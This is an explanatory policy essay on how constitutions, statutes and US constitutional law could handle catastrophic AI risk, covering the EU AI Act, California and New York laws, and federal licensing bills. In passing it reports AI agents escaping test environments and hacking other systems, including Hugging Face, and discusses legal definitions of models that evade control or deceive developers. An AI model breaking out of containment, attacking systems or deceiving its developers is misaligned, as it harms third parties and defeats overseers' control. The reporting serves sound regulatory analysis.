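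If the clause passed as drafted, it would be unclear who had to act. Its grammatical subject is artificial intelligence, which cannot owe a legal duty, and it mentions no state, developer or tester. It also sets two goals that can conflict, mitigating AI's risks and realizing its advantages. A lawyer arguing for a strict testing law could cite the first, and a developer's lawyer could answer that delaying a model frustrates the second. Greek courts can refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes, so either argument might matter in a case about an existing law, but neither would create a testing system where none existed. Greece has no leading AI developer in any case, and EU law already covers much of the field.

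Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in To Vima, an Athens newspaper, that a vague reference to AI would be a symbolic gesture. He wants enforceable duties, including a right to challenge automated decisions, independent audits of the systems government uses, and human responsibility for the results. These would make the clause a real constraint, but mostly on how the Greek state uses AI. They would not require anyone to check, before a frontier model is released, whether it could cause a catastrophe.

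Someone with a concrete injury can win a case using a vague constitutional clause. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity. Two years later the Supreme Court relied partly on that text when it ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. Girardi could name the company and the data, but someone who fears a future AI catastrophe has no comparable defendant or injury to name.

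In Mexico, two proposals in 2026 would give Congress a power rather than declare a right, by adding AI to the subjects on which Article 73 of the constitution lets it pass laws. A deputy from the Labor Party introduced one in February, according to Proceso's *La 4T busca ahora legislar sobre inteligencia artificial y dispositivos afines*. Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) reports that Gabriela Jiménez, of the governing party Morena, introduced the other in August. Either proposal would remove a possible objection to a national AI statute, though it would not oblige Congress to act. That is arguably more useful than a declared right, provided Congress then passes the statute.

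The constitution that Kazakhstan adopted on March 15, 2026, protects personal data against unlawful collection and use, "including through digital technologies." It relies on ordinary law to guarantee this protection, and the government plans to amend the administrative and criminal codes for that purpose, according to Qazinform's *New Constitution of Kazakhstan ensures protection of personal data*. The clause has a clearer purpose than the Greek one, but it deals with privacy and does not mention AI or catastrophe.

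New Hampshire considered a right that would have worked against the testing duty. In January 2025, three Republican legislators proposed adding a "right to compute" to the state constitution, which would have said that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed." Unlike the Greek clause, this was a right against interference, so a court could have enforced it by striking down a law, without designing a program or spending money. Developers would have had the motive and the lawyers to invoke it. State officials would then have had to justify any limit on training or running a large model, although the text covered individuals and might not have applied to companies. A committee voted 17 to 0 in November 2025 to recommend against the amendment, according to Plural Policy's *CACR 6* (2025). The state House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to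 LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

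## What can a statute do about catastrophic AI risk?

After a right is declared, someone still has to design the tests, pay the testers and penalize companies that skip them. In most countries, only a legislature can arrange all of that. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a statute on the most capable AI models. Each statute contains parts of the testing duty but not all of it, and several bills in Congress would go further.

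### What legislation adds

A statute can let officials examine a frontier model without the developer's consent, because it can bind companies directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models for the US government, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft law that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

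The money matters because the quality of a pre-release test depends on the agency running it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, noted that the testing requirement in one blueprint for federal law would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity." An agency with too few testers must either delay safe models or let some through without testing them properly. The institute also questioned the blueprint's plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine and government testers might be faster and more independent.

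Legislation can also protect people who report dangers from inside a company. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms, but without a statute, employees elsewhere depend on their employer's goodwill. A legislature can void such terms, forbid retaliation and let a dismissed employee sue. It can also impose strict liability, which lets victims recover damages without proving that the developer was careless.

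### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added its rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, in what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as a scramble to deal with generative AI. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk," meaning roughly that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The explanatory notes at the front of the Act mention chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

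Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses training computation as a substitute. It presumes that a model is in this class if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class.

The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

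The Act therefore contains the test but lets the developer carry it out. Companies can sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Signatories go further than the Act by promising to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A bad result from an outside evaluator does not automatically block a release, even for a signatory.

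The Commission can act on a bad result. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall works reasonably well while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it does little once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may have copied them.

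The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers think the Act exempts such testing as research.

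Those lawyers have a point, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's servers was operating in those conditions. A narrow reading of the Act would leave Europe's regulator unable to deal with a kind of accident that has already happened.

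### California's two attempts

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill than the law now in force. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm," which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, undergo an annual outside audit. Like the testing duty, SB 1047 included a release ban, which applied to models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer made the initial judgment about that risk.

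OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after several amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. Size thresholds do have this weakness, but it is an odd reason to leave the largest models uncovered too. Many supporters blamed lobbying for the veto. The legislature could have overridden it with a two-thirds vote in each house, but had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

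The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, found that sponsors of later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took this approach. Newsom signed it a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.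 Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a serious danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the safety rules. These go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer in this group.

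A developer could comply with SB 53 without any outside test, as long as it disclosed that there had been none. The state sets no safety standard and cannot refuse a release. It can enforce the company's own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate autonomously over long periods. The dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's framework, which the company can revise to make clearer but weaker commitments.

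The definition of a critical safety incident has a gap too. In general, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company may not have had to report the attack under SB 53. Public nuisance, which California's attorney general alleged in his November lawsuit, does not require death or bodily injury.

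### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its strictest provision before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, like SB 1047, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act largely copies SB 53.

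The act no longer includes the prohibition, and the maximum penalties are now $1 million and $3 million. It is still tougher than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Like SB 53, it requires developers to disclose information about tests and risks, but it doesn't require independent testing or approval before they release a model.

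### What the federal bills would compel

According to Hashim and colleagues, the three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced AI. They differ mainly in who does the testing and who sets the standard.

*The FRONTIER Act.* Obernolte and Trahan introduced this bill, which builds on the same idea as SB 53, in July 2026. Large developers would have to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and rules for licensing independent verification organizations to check the developers. The bill would set no binding federal safety standard for the models themselves. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's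 AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. The government would have the same trouble showing that a risk is imminent as claimants have had in court.

Trahan has since rewritten the bill. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December.

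Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system for advanced models is the closest match to the testing duty, and independent organizations would do the verification. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

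Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before any deployment, including internal use. The testing duty, by contrast, would apply only at release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also make companies limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people meaningfully involved in AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

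The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit the most capable systems rather than license them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. No test result would make a superintelligent system legal under this bill, whereas the testing duty lets a developer release a model once it passes.

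Some narrower bills would also impose duties on developers. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from delays, but it also allows an untested model to be released if the agency has too few staff to review it in time.

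| Law or bill | Test before release | Who tests | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Developer publishes its own risk assessment | The developer chooses | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessments under the developer's framework | Licensed organizations check the developer | Only for imminent catastrophic risk |
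| MONITOR Act | Required | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Required, also before internal use | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary can block a model |
| American AI Security Act | Required | National Security Agency | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |

All of these measures depend on testers being able to recognize a dangerous model, which is becoming more difficult. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. If the tests are unreliable, a certificate might reassure people about a model they should not trust. That is a reason to fund better tests, and perhaps to delay some models until those tests exist, but it also weakens the claim that a licensing law would prevent catastrophe.

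### Definitions that come too late or grow old

The hardest part of drafting a ban is defining what it prohibits. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes proposals for a treaty that would define artificial general intelligence as whatever could lead to human extinction. A ban has to work before the harm occurs, but under this definition the only conclusive proof that a system is covered would be the extinction itself.

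The post recommends clear thresholds instead, modeled on nuclear agreements that restrict concrete steps toward a weapon, such as test explosions. For AI, it suggests basing the thresholds on abilities such as self-copying without help, acquiring resources at scale or systematically deceiving people. It also favors strict liability for creating a system with such abilities, because a company that faces only fines after the event can look for ways around the rules.

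The criticism holds for bans defined purely by outcome, but not for every law that mentions an outcome. SB 53 uses training computation to determine which developers have duties, and 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to define the risks they must look for. A developer therefore knows that it has duties before anything goes wrong. The testing duty could work the same way, with computation determining which models need a test and the definition of catastrophe determining what the test must cover.

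Sanders and Casar's definition is more open to challenge. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill described superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," or that are capable enough to dominate humans. The first criterion could cover existing models, depending on which humans and tasks a court used for comparison. A prosecutor could not easily prove the second before a system tried to dominate humans. The precursor traits are a sensible response to the lawyer's objection, but they will work only if testers can measure each one.

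Computation thresholds have the opposite problem. They are precise but become outdated, because better training methods let developers build a model of a given ability with less computation each year. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations by outside estimates, less than a third of the European threshold, yet the model performed about as well as some leading American ones. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 becomes more serious as training methods improve.

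The usual reply is to let an agency update the thresholds. The EU's Commission can raise or lower its threshold as technology changes, unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's legislature kept this power, and a state department only recommends changes each year. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a power to *increase* the thresholds by rule but mentions no power to lower them. An agency that can only raise thresholds can exempt smaller companies, but it cannot extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation, which are the more likely problem. Delegation also depends on officials being willing to use the power, and American courts have grown stricter about how clearly Congress must grant it.

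Supporters of independent verification think that even an agency would be too slow. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it, argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, and that the government should rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also produce lenient ones, because developers that choose and pay their own verifier will tend to prefer one that passes them, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A licensing agency would have to watch for lenient verifiers.

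A definition can also miss a danger by covering the wrong systems or circumstances. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which seems to exclude any system in its first year on the market.

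The June federal draft did better on this point. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike the states' definitions, did not require actual harm. The draft also dropped the requirement that the deaths or damage come from a single incident, so a model that helped many criminals do moderate damage could count as a catastrophic risk. But it left out the states' category for models that deceive their developers.

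Lawmakers can also stage the duties, so that an imperfect definition does less harm. The EU places light documentation duties on most general-purpose models and heavier duties only on those with systemic risk. The SAFE AI Act stages its duties by date. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in mid-2027, routine testing would begin around the end of 2028, and until then the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency powers.

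### Slow passage, vetoes and lobbying

The House sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the June draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but passing a bill is harder than introducing one. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with one month left in the Congress, so it was mainly a proposal for the next one.

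The next Congress will probably care more about AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, thinks a good AI bill could get the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, but that overriding a Trump veto would be much harder. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he suggests starting with measures that might win supermajorities in both parties, such as better security against model theft and perhaps whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports.

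Another route is to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass and the president will be reluctant to veto. In November 2026, lawmakers were already trying to add chip export controls to the annual defense bill. Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act this way in January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term, when it overrode his veto of the defense bill that contained the act. But the AI provisions had little to do with the veto fight, and they funded research and coordination rather than restricting companies. A licensing system would attract much more opposition.

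Industry influence is harder to judge, because the companies want different things at different times. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline for federal legislation that included independent tests, government power to block unsafe models and possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

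Even someone who takes Amodei's proposal at face value may worry about letting developers design their own regulation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked that the government, "not AI companies," set the safety standards. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act meets that request, because developers write the frameworks that bind them.

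The technology industry has put much of its effort into seeking preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and has often lost. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would instead create a federal floor, which replaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place.

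### The case for a light federal law

Some opponents of strict rules also want Congress to pass a law, but a much lighter one. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance to address the central concerns without sacrificing innovation. In a separate article, Londono warned that rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits, and that if the government tightens the rules after each advance, they will become very burdensome.

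Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made the related argument to the House Judiciary Committee that regulation tends to help large companies because they can afford the lawyers. Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful." A single national framework would also spare developers from following many state laws at once. By the trade group's count, states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

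The paperwork argument is fairly weak against these laws, because most of SB 53's duties start at $500 million in revenue and a startup would have few or none. It would be much stronger against a licensing law that covered any model above a computation threshold, whatever the size of its developer. The patchwork argument is also weaker than the number of state bills makes it look, because most of those bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and New York amended its act to follow California's closely.

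Londono's point about the veto is harder to answer. A modest law that passes does more good than a strict one that Trump vetoes, and mandatory incident reports would give Congress better evidence for deciding whether to require tests later. But starting with a modest law works only if there is time to tighten it before a model can cause a catastrophe. Someone who expects such a model in twenty years can wait for the evidence, but a supporter of the testing duty who expects one within two years would gain little from a law that only requires reports until then.

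Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he concluded that its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. The draft's transparency and audit duties and its broadest limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. A light law that set only a federal minimum would avoid most of the harm from preemption, since California or New York could still add the testing duty, but the industry would have much less reason to support it.

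## What constitutional limits does an AI safety statute face?

A strict AI law that got past a filibuster and a veto would still have to survive court challenges. A developer that must delay a product can show the injury needed to sue more easily than people who fear a catastrophe can, and the largest developers can afford years of litigation. Suppose Congress enacts the testing duty and creates an agency in the Commerce Department to license each frontier model once a tester has certified it. Suppose it also lets the agency update the computation threshold that determines which models need a license. Developers could challenge almost every part of this law. Careful drafting would defeat most of the challenges, although some of the fixes would make the law slower or weaker.

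Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how American courts would treat a licensing system for AI models and a separate system for classifying AI research, and concluded that licensing could survive. Alex Mark did the legal analysis as a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. On its summary page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute calls the analysis a starting point and notes that the topic is outside its team's expertise.

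### Delegation

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. But Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a statute if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. This test is easy to pass. According to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935.

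The most recent challenge involved telephone subsidies. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from carriers to subsidize service for rural areas, poor customers, schools and libraries, but set no numerical limit on the amount. By early 2022 the FCC was charging carriers 25.2 percent of their projected revenue from covered services. An advocacy group called Consumers' Research argued that Congress had in effect let an agency set a tax. Six Supreme Court justices disagreed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). They held that Congress had to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and that it had done both by telling the FCC to raise a "sufficient" sum for defined purposes. The word "sufficient" meant the FCC could raise neither less nor more than those purposes required.

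The decision is also useful for AI because the statute described the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the FCC would revise as technology advanced. The Court accepted this because the FCC could still fund only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. An AI threshold could change with the technology in the same way, provided Congress explained what the threshold was for. The clause might read:

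> A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency shall review this figure every year and may raise or lower it so that the definition covers models that, according to published tests, could materially help someone kill more than 50 people.

This gives the agency a purpose and gives a judge a standard to check the agency's decision against. It also combines what *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls a statutory definition, which a legislature enacts, with a regulatory definition, which an agency issues. In comments on state bills, LawAI recommended scheduled reviews, fixed procedures and a limited range of permitted changes, partly to reassure legislators who worry that an agency will overreach.

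Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, so a stricter rule is still possible. But Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the Court has lost interest in one because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. A developer would probably do better to argue that Congress never gave the agency the power it was using.

### Who decides what the statute means?

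For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if it is carefully reasoned and consistent over time. If an AI safety statute leaves "frontier model" or "release" ambiguous, a court may reject the agency's reading even if it is reasonable.

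The Court is even more suspicious when an agency claims a very large power. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 plan to reduce carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the agency require the "best system of emission reduction," which the agency read to include shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. Applying the major questions doctrine, the Court ruled that a change this important to the economy needed "clear congressional authorization."

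Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to licensing AI, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. That is a strong argument against basing a licensing system on an old statute that never mentions AI. A new statute that orders an agency to license frontier models is much safer, because judges would not have to guess whether Congress meant to allow it. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* warns that the doctrine would "handcuff" even an agency that Congress had explicitly told to regulate AI. This seems too pessimistic about the agency's main powers, though it could well be right about problems that Congress didn't foresee.

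The major questions doctrine also looks weaker than it did in 2022. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow tariffs, but only three justices relied on the doctrine. Three others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the first three, does not insist on an explicit statement from Congress and wrote that "less obvious clues can do the trick." Notice & Comment adds that most justices require more than economic importance to apply the doctrine. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that it may matter less in future than people had expected. Drafters still have good reason to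 word a statute clearly, because doing so takes little effort and the Court could change its mind.

The harder problem is that clear wording goes out of date. Suppose Congress told the agency to "take appropriate measures against dangerous AI." The agency could try to respond to almost any new threat, but a developer would argue that Congress had never clearly authorized licensing. Now suppose Congress required a license to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency would be safe in court enforcing that rule, but it could not act against a capable model below the threshold. It would also have trouble with a dangerous model that a laboratory used only internally, because a judge would be unlikely to accept that in-house use is a "release."

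The best compromise is probably for Congress to list the actions that the agency most needs to take, such as refusing a release, stopping a developer from publishing a model's weights or halting internal use, and let the agency decide which models are capable enough to justify them. *Loper Bright* permits this. Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* also says that Congress can still delegate the power to adjust the rules if it does so expressly. But Congress should set the first threshold itself, because LawAI thinks that an agency's own definition of "frontier AI" could count as a major question.

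Congress could also attach the duties to companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment proposed this in June 2025, pointing out that American law already regulates banks and insurers as businesses because their products change quickly. A list of the largest developers would go out of date more slowly than a computation threshold, but it would miss a small company that built something dangerous.

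### How quickly can the agency change its rules?

An agency with clear authority must still follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Before issuing most binding rules, the agency must also publish a draft and consider public comments.

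Mark and Scher calculate how long this takes. The White House may spend up to 90 days reviewing an important draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final White House review may take another 90 days. That can come to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. A second statute, the Paperwork Reduction Act, applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. By Mark and Scher's list of steps, 208 days can pass before the White House budget office even begins its 60-day review of the questions. (The few frontier laboratories would not escape this by being fewer than ten, because the budget office treats any reporting requirement in a general rule as reaching ten.)

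They therefore propose that Congress exempt AI licensing and research classification from public comment, White House review and the paperwork law. Congress can do this because these procedures come from statutes and an executive order, not from the Constitution. Agencies can already skip public comment on rules about military or foreign affairs, or when they have "good cause," such as an emergency. In 2004 a federal appeals court found good cause for a rule, issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks, that let officials revoke the licenses of pilots who were security risks. But in 2022 a judge in Florida struck down the federal mask mandate for travelers partly because the government had skipped public comment without a good enough reason. An explicit exemption would be safer than relying on judges to agree that AI is an emergency.

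A complete exemption goes further than necessary, though. Public comment lets outside researchers point out that a test is useless, and it is often the only formal chance for anyone but the industry's lobbyists to influence a rule. The resulting record also helps the agency show it was not arbitrary. Congress could let a new threshold take effect immediately but expire after, say, nine months unless the agency had considered public comments and confirmed it. The agency could act against a dangerous new type of model without waiting, and its mistakes wouldn't last as long.

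### Can Congress protect the regulator from the president?

Supporters of AI regulation might want an agency whose head the president cannot fire for refusing a license. For 90 years Congress could create such an agency. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave dozens of other agencies similar protection.

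President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 without claiming they had done anything wrong, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the people who use it. The FTC used executive power when it made binding rules, decided cases against companies and sued them in federal court.

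An AI licensing agency would do at least the first two of these, so Congress almost certainly cannot protect the agency's head from dismissal. A president who wanted a particular model on the market could fire an official who refused to license it and appoint someone more willing. If Congress included the protection anyway, the rest of the law would probably survive, because the Court has usually removed only the invalid clause, but the protection would mislead the public about the agency's independence.

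The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. It upheld protections for the central bank's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition," which goes back to the national banks of the early republic and has no counterpart in AI regulation.

*Slaughter* also left some room for bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress might therefore create a protected board to test models and publish the results, and leave licensing decisions to an official the president can fire. The president could still get a model released, but would have to do so despite a public finding that it was dangerous. If that finding were legally binding, however, the board would be enforcing the law against private companies, which the Court considers executive power.

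The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other options. Congress could require Senate confirmation for more officials, a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the minority party would have to agree. The effect of these measures would depend on what happens when the agency cannot act. Under the testing duty, an agency without enough members could issue no licenses, so every new frontier model would have to wait. If the law instead approved models automatically after a deadline, the same vacancies would let every model through, which a president who opposed the law might prefer.

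The Congressional Research Service also lists procedural rules among the tools Congress still has to limit a president's influence over agencies. This is an argument against Mark and Scher's exemptions, proposed nine months before *Slaughter*. An agency that can change its rules overnight, under a head the president can fire, gives the president a great deal of control over the industry.

The majority's reasoning has democratic appeal because voters know whom to blame if the president controls the regulator, but they can punish a president for a catastrophe only after it has happened.

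### Are AI models speech?

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Developers could argue that a licensing law does this by restricting both computer code and the text that models generate.

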